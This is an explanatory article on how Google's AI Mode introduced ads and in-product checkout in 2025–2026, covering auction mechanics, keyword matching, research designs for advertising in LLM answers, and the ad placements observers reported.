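# Advertising and checkout in Google's AI Mode

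## What Google announced in February 2026

AI Mode is the part of Google Search where an AI model writes answers to users' questions and follow-up questions. In February 2026, Google and its parent company, Alphabet, made announcements a week apart about how AI Mode would earn money and how people could shop in it.

On Alphabet's *2025 Q4 Earnings Call* (2026), held on 4 February, Google's chief business officer, Philipp Schindler, told investors that the company was "in the early stages of experimenting with AI Mode monetization", for example by "testing ads below the AI response". Schindler also mentioned Direct Offers, a pilot in which retailers show a discount to AI Mode shoppers who seem ready to buy, and said that people would soon be able to buy from some merchants without leaving AI Mode.

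On 11 February, Google's head of ads and commerce, Vidhya Srinivasan (2026), announced a test of a new ad format for retailers in *What to expect in digital advertising and commerce in 2026*, a yearly letter to the advertising industry. AI Mode already recommended products that nobody had paid to place there. The new format adds retailers that sell those products below the unpaid results, under the label "Sponsored". Retailers in the test are therefore paying for the chance to sell products that AI Mode has recommended anyway. Srinivasan justified the format with Google's own research on 4,773 people in the US, which found AI Mode more helpful for shopping when users could easily compare brands and stores. This is weak support, because the letter gives the study's title, size and dates but no figures for this finding.

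Srinivasan also announced a checkout inside AI Mode, which was "rolling out now, letting US shoppers buy items from Etsy and Wayfair". Etsy is a marketplace for small sellers, and Wayfair is an online furniture shop.

### AI Mode, AI Overviews and the Gemini app

Google offers the public AI-written answers in several places, and the February announcements did not apply to all of them alike.

AI Mode has its own tab in Google Search, beside Images, Videos and Shopping (Rijo, *Explaining AI Mode*, 2026). People can ask a question by text, voice or picture. Google then splits the question into several related searches and runs them at the same time, a technique called query fan-out, and one of its Gemini models writes a single answer from the results, with links. People can ask follow-up questions without repeating the context. In an example from Google's *AI Overviews and the AI Mode experiment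 in Search* (2025), someone asks for a comparison of cats and dogs and then asks "Which one lives longer?", and the reply is still about cats and dogs. On the February call, Alphabet's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, said that AI Mode queries were three times as long as traditional searches, that nearly one in six used voice or images, and that a significant portion now led to a follow-up.

The product was then less than a year old. Google had introduced AI Mode on 5 March 2025 as an opt-in experiment for paying subscribers in the US, opened it to the US public that May, and expanded it globally in October. By the time of Srinivasan's letter more than 75 million people used it each day, according to PPC Land's *Google unveils shopping ads in AI Mode doubling down on conversational commerce* (2026). In May 2026 Google put the figure at over a billion a month, as reported in PC Gamer's *AI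 Mode has been a revelation, our biggest upgrade to Search ever*. (A daily count and a monthly count are different measures, so the two numbers do not give a growth rate.)

An AI Overview is a short AI-written summary above the usual links on a Google results page. Google shows one automatically when its systems determine that a summary would help. AI Mode gives a written answer to many more questions. It uses different models and techniques, so its answer and links can differ from those in an AI Overview for the same question. AI Overviews reach more people, over 2.5 billion a month by Google's count in May 2026.

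AI Overviews and AI Mode have been getting less distinct. In late January 2026, Google began letting people ask a follow-up question from an AI Overview and continue in AI Mode (Thurrott, *Google's AI Overviews In Search Now Let Mobile Users Ask Follow-Up Questions*). By July, Pichai (2026) was describing them as "one seamless Search experience" in *Q2 2026 earnings call*.

The Gemini app is a separate chatbot that people open instead of Google Search. It had over 750 million monthly users in February 2026 and passed a billion that October (Rijo, 2026, *Gemini app gains 350m users in a year to pass 1bn*). The new checkout covered both AI Mode and the Gemini app, but the ad tests did not include the Gemini app. When an analyst on the February call asked about making money from the app, Schindler said Google was focused on the free version and on subscriptions, and added, "we're not rushing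 anything here".

### How a search ad earns money

Advertisers on Google Search bid the most they are willing to pay for a click, and they usually pay only when someone clicks. For each search, Google runs a separate auction for each part of the page where ads can go. It gives every ad a score, called Ad Rank, which combines the bid with the quality of the ad and the page it links to, the context of the search (the words, the person's location, the device and the time) and a few other factors, so the highest bid does not necessarily win. An ad must also meet a minimum score for each position.

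Google's *Actual cost-per-click (CPC)* gives an example with five advertisers whose Ad Ranks are 80, 50, 30, 10 and 5. An ad needs an Ad Rank of 40 to appear above the search results, so only the ads with 80 and 50 appear there. The advertiser with 80 pays just enough per click to beat 50, and the advertiser with 50 pays just enough to clear the minimum of 40. The minimum below the results is 8, so the ads with 30 and 10 appear there. The advertiser with 30 pays just enough to beat 10, and the advertiser with 10 pays just enough to clear 8. The ad with 5 does not appear.

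Suppose the top advertiser bid $2.00 per click, but $1.40 was enough to stay ahead. If a hundred people see the ad and four click on it, the advertiser pays Google $1.40 for each click, or $5.60 in total, and nothing for the other ninety-six views.

Google calls its example simplified, and the actual rules differ in some ways. A wide lead in Ad Rank can raise the winner's price above what the runner-up alone would set, and an advertiser that uses automated bidding can pay more than its stated maximum.

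Under this arrangement, an ad that people see but don't click earns nothing, so position matters a good deal. On an ordinary results page, ads above the results usually attract more clicks than ads below them, and often cost more per click. That pattern may not hold in AI Mode, where a written answer replaces the list of links. Neither Schindler nor Srinivasan said in February how the auction would price an ad below that answer. Alphabet's accounts later gave a rough indication of the result. In October, *Google Says Lower AI Mode Monetization Weighed On Search Growth* (Southern, 2026) reported that Google had named AI Mode as one reason for slower growth in search revenue.

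### Shopping ads and Merchant Center

An ordinary text ad depends on keywords, the search terms for which the advertiser wants to appear. A Shopping ad, by contrast, is a paid product card with a picture, a title, a price and the name of the shop. Google's *What makes up a Shopping ad* explains that Google generates the card from information the retailer has already supplied.

That information goes into Merchant Center, Google's service for retailers' product data. A retailer uploads a feed, a file listing its products with their images, descriptions and prices, and then links its Merchant Center account to its account on Google Ads, where it buys the advertising. Google then makes the cards and matches them to searches. According to Google's *About Product data*, the matching relies on attributes such as condition, availability and price instead of the keywords used in a text campaign. The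 retailer still bids, but on groups of products. Google advises retailers to update the feed whenever their inventory changes, because the ads show the price and stock listed there.

Google's *About Shopping ads* illustrates the appeal with a shopper who searches for "fish bowl". The cards show each bowl's appearance and price, so the shopper has a good idea of the purchase before clicking. This benefits a retailer that pays per click, because people who dislike the bowl or the price can skip the ad without the retailer being charged.

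Retailers buy Shopping ads through Shopping campaigns, where they pay per click, or through Performance Max campaigns, where Google's software handles much of the matching, wording and placement. Performance Max runs the ads across Search, YouTube, Gmail, Maps and other Google services, and retailers may pay on another basis, such as per thousand times an ad is shown.

### From the first tests to the January launch

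Google first tested ads in AI Overviews in October 2024, according to PPC Land. On 21 May 2025, Google (2025) announced that it was starting to test ads in AI Mode too, and that they might appear "below and integrated into AI Mode responses". In its example, a person asks how to build a website for a small business with limited resources, and AI Mode gives a step-by-step guide, to which Google might add an ad for a website builder. The test ran only in the US, on computers and phones, and every ad had a "Sponsored" label, according to Search Engine Roundtable's *Google Ads Come To AI Mode & AI Overviews Desktop*.

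Advertisers were eligible to take part without buying anything new if they already ran Performance Max or Shopping campaigns, or text campaigns that used broad match. Broad match is a setting that lets Google show an ad for searches related to the advertiser's keywords as well as for the keywords themselves.

Rijo writes that Google announced the AI Mode tests in September 2025, at an event called Think Week, but Google's own post is almost four months older. The "early stages" Schindler described in February 2026 had therefore lasted more than eight months. Only the format for retailers and the working checkout were new that month.

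Google had prepared for both the discounts and the checkout in January. On 11 January 2026, around the National Retail Federation's annual trade show in New York, it launched the Universal Commerce Protocol (UCP), an open standard that AI services and retailers' systems use to exchange the information needed for a purchase. Google's post *New tech and tools for retailers to succeed in an agentic shopping era* also introduced Direct Offers, the discount feature, with Petco, e.l.f. Cosmetics, Samsonite, Rugs USA and merchants on the e-commerce platform Shopify among the first partners. Shoppers could not yet use the checkout, but Google wrote that UCP would "soon" power one for eligible US retailers.

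### What was running and what was not

According to PPC Land's timeline, Target and Walmart enabled checkout through UCP on 11 January. This contradicts Google's own statements, because a month later Srinivasan still listed both companies, along with Shopify, as "coming soon".

Observers outside Google have confirmed the checkout for Etsy and Wayfair. Search Engine Roundtable's *Google AI Mode Launches UCP-Powered Checkout* (2026), published on 12 February, reproduced screenshots from Glenn Gabe and Brodie Clark, who follow changes to Google Search. Gabe's showed a buy button and then the checkout, all inside AI Mode. The article's writer could not see the feature yet, as one would expect while Google was still rolling it out. Clark found the "Buy" button on Wayfair's free listings, which are product entries that shops don't pay Google to show, so a purchase in AI Mode need not begin with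 an ad.

| Part | State on 11 February 2026 | Who said so |
|---|---|---|
| Ads below AI Mode's answers | Test | Alphabet |
| Sponsored format for retailers | Test | Srinivasan |
| Similar formats outside retail, such as travel | Test | Srinivasan |
| Direct Offers with discounts | Pilot with selected retailers | Google |
| Direct Offers with loyalty benefits and product bundles | Promise, no date | Srinivasan |
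| Checkout for Etsy and Wayfair goods | Live for some US shoppers, rollout under way | Srinivasan, Search Engine Roundtable |
| Checkout for Shopify, Target and Walmart | Promise, "coming soon" | Srinivasan |
| Ads in the Gemini app | No plans announced | Alphabet |

Search Engine Journal's *Google's Ads Chief Details UCP Expansion, New AI Mode Ads* (2026) pointed out that Google had already announced most of the letter's contents in January or on the earnings call, and that Srinivasan gave no launch dates for the features due later in the year. Retailers also still didn't know how to opt in, what they could control from Merchant Center, or what reports they would get on their sales, all questions the same publication had raised in January.

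## How a long question is matched to an ad

Advertisers on ordinary Google Search bid on short phrases such as "kitten heels" or "pool vacuum", but people in AI Mode more often write whole sentences. For more than a year, Google has told investors, advertisers and the public that AI Mode queries are about three times as long as traditional searches.

### The claim about query length

When Google introduced AI Mode in India in June 2025, it wrote that early testers' queries were "2-3x the length of traditional searches". Those testers had chosen to try an experiment that Google promoted for complex questions, so we would expect their queries to be long. In October 2025, as AI Mode reached more than 200 countries and territories, Google put the figure at "nearly three times longer". On the February 2026 earnings call, Pichai put it at three times longer.

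The fullest version came in May 2026 from Shivani Mohan, who leads data science and user research for Google Search. Mohan (2026), in *How AI Mode is changing the way people search in the U.S.*, wrote that the average AI Mode search was "triple the length of a traditional Search query". In a version for businesses, Mohan gave the source as Google's internal search data for the US from April 2025 to May 2026. (This wording also settles a small ambiguity, since "three times longer" could strictly mean four times as long.)

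Google repeated the claim twice on 28 October 2026. Shashi Thakur, who runs Google's search ads business, made it in a blog post about AI Mode ads, which Rijo (2026) quoted in *Advertisers in 10 more countries can't opt out of Google's AI Mode*. The same day, Mohan said on Google's advertising podcast that query length "has increased 3x". Rijo (2026) pointed out in *Google tells advertisers AI search queries now run 3x longer* that the podcast gave no market, period or baseline. Without those details, a listener could easily conclude that Google searches in general had tripled in length. The May data don't show that, because they compare two products in one country.

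Even the May figure comes with little supporting detail. Google's *How people are using AI Mode in the U.S.*, the 27-page report that accompanied Mohan's post, contains no word counts and no distribution of query lengths, though it notes that short and long queries are both growing. An average can triple in different ways. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a traditional search has four words and an AI Mode query has twelve on average. Nearly everyone might type about twelve words, or nine people in ten might still type four while the tenth pastes in 84. In the second case, most AI Mode queries would still look like the searches that advertisers already bid on.

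The comparison also can't show that AI Mode makes people write longer questions. People may take their long questions to AI Mode and keep typing short ones into the ordinary search box. According to Google's report, shoppers often start with traditional Search and click into AI Mode to go deeper, which offers some support for this explanation.

The figure also doesn't measure how many of these people want to buy anything. The report's ten leading topics include fashion and food, but also creative writing, schoolwork, exercise and coding. In one long sample query, the user asks for sarcastic sticky notes for a spouse of six years, and it is hard to see what anyone would advertise beneath it. The report ranks the shopping subjects that lead to follow-up questions, with electronics first, but doesn't give the share of AI Mode queries that concern shopping.

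Long questions have been hard for Google to match with ads. On Alphabet's February call, Schindler said that Gemini's ability to interpret intent had helped Google show ads on long, complicated searches that were previously "challenging to monetize". Schindler added that Google had released Gemini-based improvements to its understanding of queries almost monthly for two years, and that these had contributed to a "meaningful reduction" in irrelevant ads, but gave no figure.

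### From the question to an estimate of intent

In one sample query from Google's report, someone who finds kitten heels (low, thin heels) cute asks AI Mode to "help me find a mesh pair at various price points". Only a few of the query's 17 words describe the product.

AI Mode first splits a question into many searches, a technique called query fan-out. The searches cover the web and Google's own sources, including shopping data for billions of products, according to Google's post on India. For the kitten heels, they might include cheap mesh heels, designer mesh heels and reviews of their comfort. These examples are guesses, because Google has documented the technique in general but not the searches it produces for this question.

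When Google describes how it matches ads, it mentions the person's query and the AI-written response, but not these smaller searches in between. Its descriptions therefore don't support the idea that it runs a separate ad auction for each one, even though the searches look much like the short phrases that advertisers bid on. The searches probably affect the ads indirectly, because their results shape the answer and Google uses the answer to choose ads.

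Google's software also estimates whether the person might want to buy something. The most detailed public account of this step is Google's help page *About ads and AI Overviews*, which covers the summaries on ordinary results pages. Ads can appear with an AI Overview if the software detects commercial intent and Google has good ads that are relevant to the query. An ad inside the Overview must also be relevant to the Overview's content.

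Google's newer help page for AI Mode, quoted in *Google Expands Ads In AI Mode In More Countries* (Schwartz, 2026), gives the condition that "a search or conversation has commercial relevance". The word "conversation" suggests that earlier questions count. If the person looking for kitten heels then asked "do they come in wide sizes?", the software would need the first question to identify what "they" refers to.

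In October 2026 Google changed its privacy policy so that insights from a person's Gmail, Photos and Drive can also shape the ads in AI Mode if the person has connected those apps, as Osmundson (2026) reported in *Google Privacy Update Lets Connected Apps Shape AI Mode Ads*. Matching evidently works without such data, because ads have appeared in AI Mode for people who weren't signed in to a Google account.

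### Keywords and AI Max

Suppose three shoe shops (all invented) could serve the person who wants mesh kitten heels.

The first shop has bid on "mesh kitten heels" with exact match, which limits the ad to searches with the same meaning as the keyword. The second shop has bid on "party shoes" with broad match, which also covers related searches. Phrase match falls between the two, covering searches that include the keyword's meaning along with other things. The third shop has bid on neither phrase, but it has a web page full of mesh heels and has switched on AI Max.

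AI Max, a set of optional features for text campaigns, widens the matching in two ways. It treats exact and phrase keywords as if they were broad, and it adds keywordless matching, which works from the advertiser's own material and needs no list of search terms. Google's Ads Liaison, Ginny Marvin, explained both in a question-and-answer session covered by Search Engine Land's *Ginny Marvin clarifies AI Max, AI Search ads*. Google's guide to AI Max calls one form of keywordless matching "asset-based targeting", where the assets are the headlines, descriptions and other parts from which Google assembles an ad. AI Max can then adapt the ad's wording to the search and choose which page of the shop's website the ad opens. The third shop's ad could therefore appear for a question its owner never anticipated, with a headline written by AI Max.

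Performance Max has no conventional keyword list to widen. Google's software works from the retailer's product data and other material instead.

Marvin said in May 2026 that advertisers didn't have to use AI Max to appear in AI-written answers, and that broad match was enough. Some advertisers had assumed that AI Max would become compulsory.

Google explains on its help page that it favors these looser methods because AI Overviews appear mostly for complex questions, which advertisers are unlikely to have chosen as keywords. In its example, a person searches "why is my pool green and how do I clean it", and the Overview suggests testing the water and removing debris or vacuuming the pool. Google can then show an ad for pool vacuum cleaners, although the person asked about neither vacuums nor shopping. A shop that had bid only on the exact phrase "pool vacuum cleaner" would not reach this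 person.

For a long time, Google did not let exact and phrase match keywords bring up ads in its AI-written answers. If an advertiser bid on the same words with both exact and broad match, the exact keyword could stop the broad one from bringing up their ad. Marvin later said that exact keywords no longer blocked broad ones in this way, according to Search Engine Land's *Google: Exact match keywords won't block broad match in AI Max*.

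The rule has since loosened. In September 2026 Google was testing exact and phrase match ads in AI Mode for people with clear, direct intent (Adegbola 2026, *Google tests traditional Search campaigns in AI Mode*). On 28 October it changed its help page to make exact and phrase match keywords eligible when a query "expresses direct commercial intent" (Schwartz 2026, *Google Ads Exact & Phrase Match Eligible For AI Overviews*). The request for mesh kitten heels would probably qualify, and the question about the green pool probably wouldn't. Google's software determines which queries qualify, and advertisers can only guess where the cutoff is.

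Public evidence on how well AI Max works in AI Mode is limited. On the February call, Schindler said AI Max had brought the fashion retailer Aritzia an 80% "incremental uplift in conversion value", meaning more value from purchases and other actions the retailer counts as successes. Alphabet chose the example, didn't describe the comparison behind the figure, and didn't separate AI Mode from the rest of Search.

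### How the answer affects the choice of ad

On the October podcast, Marvin said that Google matches ads in its AI search products to "both the query and the content of the AI response". This is the clearest statement that the approach in the pool example extends to AI Mode. It also implies that at least part of the answer must exist, or the software must be able to predict its content fairly well, before Google can settle on the ads.

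On 6 November 2026, Barry Schwartz of Search Engine Roundtable tested AI Mode by asking which foldable phone to get. Rijo (2026) describes his screenshot of the results in *Google AI Mode ads appear as deep as the fourth follow-up question*. AI Mode recommended five phones, including Samsung's Galaxy Z Fold 8 and Motorola's Razr Fold. Two of the four ads below the answer were for versions of the Z Fold 8. The other two were for phones the answer hadn't listed, a larger Samsung and an older Motorola.

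Schwartz then mentioned loving iPhones and asked whether "the duo" needed a case. AI Mode recommended one and named Apple, dbrand and Spigen as makers. One of the ads that followed was for an iPhone Duo case from a different company, Vyrloom.

These results fit Marvin's description, but they would also fit a system that matched ads only to Schwartz's questions, because both questions make the product fairly clear on their own. A better test would use questions like the one about the pool, where the product appears only in the answer, and repeat them enough times to see whether the ads change when the answer does. The screenshot does suggest that a company can advertise beneath an answer that recommends its competitors.

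### What Google has said about the auction

Google does not appear to have published rules for the AI Mode auction, but it has published some for AI Overviews. Ads above and below an Overview follow "the existing auction ranking system and signals", according to its help page. An ad inside an Overview has to win the auction and suit both the query and the Overview.

AI Mode probably uses the ordinary ad auction, with the answer as an extra signal. This is inferred from the fact that Google draws the ads from the same campaigns and counts them in the same reports. Google has not said what minimum score an ad needs to appear below an AI Mode answer, how much weight relevance to the answer carries, or whether each follow-up question starts a new auction.

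This example shows what such an arrangement could mean for the kitten heels, using invented numbers and simpler rules than Google's. There are two places for ads. Each shop's score is its bid multiplied by a quality rating, which includes how well its product suits the answer. The minimum score is 0.50, and a shop whose product doesn't suit the answer at all can't take part.

| Shop | Product | Bid per click | Quality | Score | Result |
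|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Mesh kitten heels | $1.00 | 0.9 | 0.90 | First place, pays $0.80 |
| B | Mesh kitten heels | $0.80 | 0.9 | 0.72 | Second place, pays $0.67 |
| C | Leather kitten heels | $1.50 | 0.4 | 0.60 | No place |
| D | Mesh running shoes | $2.00 | none | none | Excluded |

Shop A pays $0.80 per click, just enough to match B's score (0.72 divided by 0.9). Shop B pays about $0.67, just enough to match C's score (0.60 divided by 0.9). Shop D made the highest bid but gets no ad. If a shopper clicks both ads, Google earns about $1.47.

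Suppose AI Mode's answer had also said that leather kitten heels last longer than mesh ones. Shop C's product suits this answer better, so its quality rating rises to 0.7 and its score to 1.05. Although no shop has changed its bid, C takes first place and pays about $1.29 per click, A drops to second and pays $0.80, and B's ad is no longer shown. One click on each ad now earns Google $2.09.

In Google's descriptions, the answer influences the ads, and nothing in them suggests that bids affect what AI Mode writes. But if the real auction resembles this one, the wording of an answer is worth money to the shops and to Google, even though the answer contains no advertising.

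Broad matching can also raise the price an advertiser pays, which Google doesn't mention in its explanation. In the same example, if B and C had bid on exact phrases that didn't fit the question, only shop A would have matched. A would have needed to clear only the minimum score and would have paid about $0.56 per click. Broad matching lets B and C reach this shopper, but it also raises A's price to $0.80. Without it, long, unusual questions would tend to attract few bidders, so Google has a financial reason to prefer broad matching as well as the practical one it gives.

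### Auction designs from researchers

Economists and computer scientists have also been working on a more radical approach, which puts advertising into the answer itself. Google researchers began studying this early. In *Mechanism Design for Large Language Models* (2023), Dütting and colleagues proposed an auction in which each advertiser has its own language model, and bids determine how much weight each model gets as the system writes a shared text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. In *Auctions with LLM Summaries* (2024), Dubey and colleagues studied bidding for prominence in a paragraph that summarizes several ads.

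Newer designs differ mainly in how far they let money into the writing.

*Ad Insertion in LLM-Generated Responses* (2026) is the most conservative of them. The platform inserts a fixed number of ads into slots in a response, with at most one ad per slot and one slot per advertiser. Advertisers bid on genres, stating how much appearing in each kind of content is worth to them, because bidding on individual responses would be impractical when every response is new. The platform then estimates how coherently each ad would fit and combines those estimates with the bids. An advertiser's gain is the value of the slot it wins minus the price it pays. Advertisers bid to have their ads seen, whereas on Google Search they usually pay for clicks.

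*Mechanism Design for Quality-Preserving LLM Advertising* (2026) describes a system in which advertisers' bids affect how the response is written. The system divides the response into segments, which can be tokens, sentences or paragraphs, and holds a separate auction for each. The bids determine each advertiser's payment and a number between 0 and 1 that is in effect its share of influence over that segment. Unpaid content competes for the same influence. The model draws on the ads and other documents while it writes, so it doesn't need retraining when the ads change. The aim is to earn ad revenue while keeping the response close to what the model would have written without ads.

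*LLM-Auction* (2025) removes the separate auction step. The language model receives the user's question and all the bids, then writes a response that includes the ads, so writing the response also determines which ads win. Training rewards the model for the value it creates for advertisers and penalizes it for breaking the rules on ad placement. A second penalty grows as its responses drift from those of the original model, measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much two sets of probabilities differ. If this second penalty is too low, the model would presumably favor selling over answering the question, while a very high penalty would leave the bids with little effect on the response.

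*LLM-Auction* also sets two conditions for the payments. An advertiser that wants the most value for a given return on its spending should do best by bidding what an ad is worth to it, and no advertiser should expect to pay more than the value it gets. The first condition is hard to meet at scale, and the paper allows platforms to relax it in commercial use so they can calculate prices efficiently.

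In AI Mode as Google has presented it, ads appear in sections labeled "Sponsored", an arrangement that none of these designs describes. *Ad Insertion in LLM-Generated Responses* comes closest, because the platform judges how well a finished ad fits its surroundings. Google's arrangement avoids a problem that arises when bids alter the sentences. If an advertiser has paid for 30% of the influence over a paragraph, it isn't obvious what a "Sponsored" label should cover.

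### What advertisers can control

An advertiser runs an ordinary Google Ads campaign, and Google decides whether to show the ads in AI Mode. The advertiser's main choice is the type of campaign.

| Campaign or setting | What Google matches to the question | Eligible for AI Mode |
|---|---|---|
| Text ads with exact or phrase match | The advertiser's keywords | When the query expresses direct commercial intent |
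| Text ads with broad match | Keywords and related searches | Yes |
| Text ads with AI Max | Keywords, related searches and the advertiser's own material | Yes |
| Shopping | Product data | Yes |
| Performance Max | Product data and other material from the advertiser | Yes |

Eligible campaigns enter automatically, and advertisers can't opt out of AI Mode alone, as Rijo reported when Google extended the ads to ten more countries. Google's help page has the same policy for AI Overviews and adds that advertisers can't choose to appear only there. Google gives no reason for either rule. Advertisers could opt out indirectly by running only text ads with exact or phrase match, but the October 2026 change to the help page partly removed that option.

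In May, Marvin described AI Brief, a new control then due within months for English-language text campaigns with AI Max. It lets advertisers write instructions for the software, such as "never mention prices", or describe the audiences and search intent they want. They can preview sample ads and queries before anything runs. Advertisers can use AI Brief to influence the matching and wording, but not to turn ads in AI Mode on or off.

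Google keeps ads out of AI Overviews on sensitive subjects. Its list names adult content, alcohol, gambling, finance, healthcare and politics but ends with "and more", so a business in a related field can't be sure whether its ads are eligible. If AI Mode follows the same list, advertisers can't reach people through many long questions. Google's report on AI Mode includes health among the ten leading topics. Personal development is another, and its sample query is a finance question about what to do with a retirement account after changing jobs.

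Retailers have the most influence through their product data, because the Merchant Center feed also supplies the product ads in AI Mode (Adam, 2026, *How To Advertise In Google AI Mode For Ecommerce*). On its help page about AI Overviews, Google advises retailers to keep descriptions, prices, promotions, shipping and returns up to date and to provide many varied images. On the October podcast, Marvin also pointed retailers to six optional feed fields.

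In Google's usage report, the attributes that AI Mode shoppers ask about most are price, location, color, brand and availability, followed by size and material, which suggests why the optional fields could matter. A shop that sells mesh kitten heels but leaves the material out of its feed gives the software less information to match, and may lose the ad placement to a shop that included it. This is a reasonable inference from how Shopping ads work, but Google has released no data on how much any one field helps.

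Advertisers have little way to check whether any of these efforts work. Google counts ads in AI Mode and AI Overviews together with other ads at the top of the results page, and Marvin confirmed in May that no separate breakdown was available. Suppose a shop's report shows 1,000 clicks and 40 sales. If 900 of the clicks came from ordinary search and 100 from AI Mode, the AI Mode clicks might have produced none of the sales or 20 of them. The totals would be the same either way, but in the second case the shop would probably want to bid more for AI Mode if it could.

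Google's help page about AI Overviews explains the lack of a breakdown by saying that its reports focus on what is "most actionable", that these ads are at an early stage, and that it is still working out what the reporting should look like. The first reason is partly circular, because a breakdown would be more actionable if Google let advertisers target these placements or opt out of them. Even without those controls, a shop that knew its AI Mode clicks rarely led to sales could lower its bids overall, change its match settings or improve its product data.

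The gap has widened now that ads can also follow later questions in a conversation. Google doesn't break down its figures by turn, as Rijo noted, so a shop can't tell whether a buyer clicked after the first answer or the fourth.

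## Where the ads appear and what they look like

Google's reports don't show advertisers where in AI Mode their ads appeared, so the public relies on Google's announcements and on screenshots from people who follow Google Search professionally. A screenshot proves that one person saw an ad in a certain place on a certain day, but not how often Google puts ads there or whether it kept doing so after a test.

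By November 2026 there were nine reported placements and formats, although some of them may be the same thing under two names.

| Placement or format | First reported | Position | How it became known |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ads below the answer | May 2025 | After the end of the answer | Google announced a test |
| Retailer listings | February 2026 | Below unpaid product recommendations | Google announced a test |
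| Sponsored stores | March 2026 | In the panel that opens when someone clicks a product | Glenn Gabe saw them |
| Conversational Discovery ads | May 2026 | Not specified | Google announced a test |
| Highlighted Answers | May 2026 | In a list of recommendations | Google announced a test |
| Shopping carousel | August 2026 | Inside the answer | Brodie Clark saw it |
| Text-link ads | September 2026 | Set out like part of the answer | Sachin Patel saw them |
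| Multiturn ads | October 2026 | With answers to follow-up questions | Google announced a launch |
| Local-retailer pack | November 2026 | After the end of the answer | Glenn Gabe saw it |

Google promises to label every ad in AI Mode "Sponsored." Its only general condition for showing an ad is that the search or conversation is commercially relevant, and it has said little about what else triggers each placement.

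### Below the answer

The oldest placement is a block of ads after the end of the answer. Google announced a test of it in May 2025. According to MediaPost's *Google Begins Displaying Ads In 'AI Mode'*, Greg Sterling of Near Media later saw some of these ads when he searched for a heating and air-conditioning company in Google Labs, where people can try experimental features. Clark then found similar ads outside Labs by searching for a plumber. These searches were easy cases for Google's software, because someone who looks for a plumber usually wants to hire one. Apart from the "Sponsored" tag, the ads resembled the unpaid link cards above them.

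By the following summer, such ads were common on searches of this kind. *Google AI Mode Shows Ads On 1 In 3 Commercial Keywords* (Southern, 2026) reports an analysis that found text ads on nearly a third of the commercial keywords tested. The answers rarely cited the advertisers, so a company can buy an ad below an answer that doesn't cite it. The analysis covered only searches with an obvious commercial purpose, so the share across everything people ask in AI Mode, including schoolwork and creative writing, must be lower, perhaps much lower.

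The block of ads has also grown. In early November 2026, Patel posted a screenshot showing four ads for a single query. Schwartz (2026) wrote in *Google AI Mode With Four Ads* that AI Mode had usually shown one or two ads and occasionally three, but wasn't sure that four was new. Ordinary Google results pages have carried up to four ads since 2016, so AI Mode may simply be matching them.

### Retailer listings and sponsored stores

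The February format starts with products that AI Mode has recommended without payment and adds shops that sell them. It can therefore appear only when AI Mode has recommended something that a retailer stocks, so a commercial question about plumbers, for example, would not trigger it. CMOtech reported that the test was limited to the US.

Six weeks later Gabe found an ad unit that Google had not mentioned. Search Engine Roundtable's *Sponsored Stores Spotted in AI Mode As Google Expands Ads* (2026) reports that Gabe ran a shopping search and clicked a product in the answer, which opened the usual panel of shopping information on the right. Further down the panel was a heading Gabe had not seen in AI Mode before, "Sponsored Stores".

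PPC Land's *Sponsored stores and quick web results spotted inside Google AI Mode* describes a search for men's chinos from Gap. A panel showed prices and sizes and compared sellers, with a sponsored unit above the free "All stores" list. The only sponsored store was Gap itself, at $29.00. Gap was apparently paying to be the first seller listed for its own trousers, presumably to keep shoppers who had already chosen them from buying them elsewhere.

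Sponsored stores look much like the format Srinivasan described in February. Both list retailers that sell a product AI Mode has already shown, and both carry a sponsored label. In Srinivasan's description, the retailers appeared below the recommendations, whereas Gabe had to click a product to see them. The two may be one format, or two versions of one test. PPC Land treated sponsored stores as unannounced.

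Everyone who scrolls to the end of an answer can see the ads below it, including people who are only curious. Sponsored stores appear inside a product's panel, which only people interested in that product click to open. Fewer people see these stores, but a larger share of them are probably close to buying.

### The formats announced in May

Google's *A new generation of ads for the AI era of Search* (2026) introduced two more formats on 20 May. In both, Google's Gemini model writes part of the ad.

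A Conversational Discovery ad responds to the specific question someone has asked. In Google's example, a person wants their home to smell like "fancy spas or a rainy forest" without much upkeep. Gemini builds an ad for that search, choosing the product features relevant to it. An ad for a hypothetical electric scent diffuser might mention a forest scent and a refill that lasts two months. Someone worried about a cat might instead see an ad for the same diffuser that covered pet safety.

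Highlighted Answers appear when AI Mode replies to a question with a list. When someone asks for the best language apps to use before a trip, an advertiser's app can appear on the list itself if Google judges the ad to be highly relevant and of high quality. The advertiser pays for a place among the recommendations. This goes further than the February format, in which retailers paid for the chance to sell a product that AI Mode had chosen. Google doesn't explain whether the app must be one that AI Mode would have recommended anyway, and this greatly affects how useful the list is to a reader.

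Each format also includes what Google calls an "independent AI explainer", in which Gemini evaluates the product and summarizes information about it. PPC Land's *Google's new AI search ad formats reshape how brands reach buyers* reports that the explainer appears beside the advertiser's material and that the advertiser has no input into it. Dan Taylor, Google's vice president of global ads, told reporters that the explainer could compare the product with information from the unpaid search results, Marketing Brew reported.

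Broadly, the advertiser supplies a campaign, its own text and images, and the website or product data behind them. Gemini adapts the pitch to the user's question in a Conversational Discovery ad. Gemini also writes the explainer in both formats. Google recommends AI Max or Performance Max for advertisers who want to use the new formats.

"Independent" here means independent of the advertiser. Google usually earns money when someone clicks an ad, so it has an interest in how persuasive the whole ad is, including the explainer. One test of the explainer's independence would be how it describes a product with a serious weakness. Google's announcement doesn't cover that case or say whether an advertiser can have an explainer it dislikes removed.

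Google supported the new formats with a survey in which 75% of people said they made faster, more confident decisions using AI Mode. According to the footnote, the respondents were 13,189 online shoppers in 25 countries who already used AI Overviews, AI Mode or both for shopping. The sample therefore excluded people who had tried these tools and given up on them, and it may have included people who used only AI Overviews. The finding also concerns AI Mode as a whole, so it can't show that an ad with an explainer helps anyone decide.

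Google was testing both formats in the US, on phones and computers. Jyll Saskin Gales, who hosts the podcast Inside Google Ads, was later asked whether they were appearing in real accounts and said it was "still too early".

Google announced two related formats for Search at the same time. AI-powered Shopping ads include a short explanation by Gemini of why a product, such as an espresso machine, may suit the person searching. Business Agent for Leads puts a chatbot inside an ad. For example, a student comparing universities can ask questions in a university's ad and get answers based on that university's website.

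### Inside the answer

Google wrote in May 2025 that ads might appear both below AI Mode's answers and "integrated into" them. The clearest example of an integrated ad came in late August 2026, when Clark posted a screenshot of a carousel, a row of Shopping ads that the user can scroll sideways, in the middle of an answer. Schwartz (2026) reports in *Google AI Mode Inline Shopping Carousel Ads & Single Ad Unit* that Clark called it "a big change" and said it was the first time the carousel had appeared within a response. Another ad unit appeared at the bottom of the same answer. Clark later found a version with a single product instead of a row.

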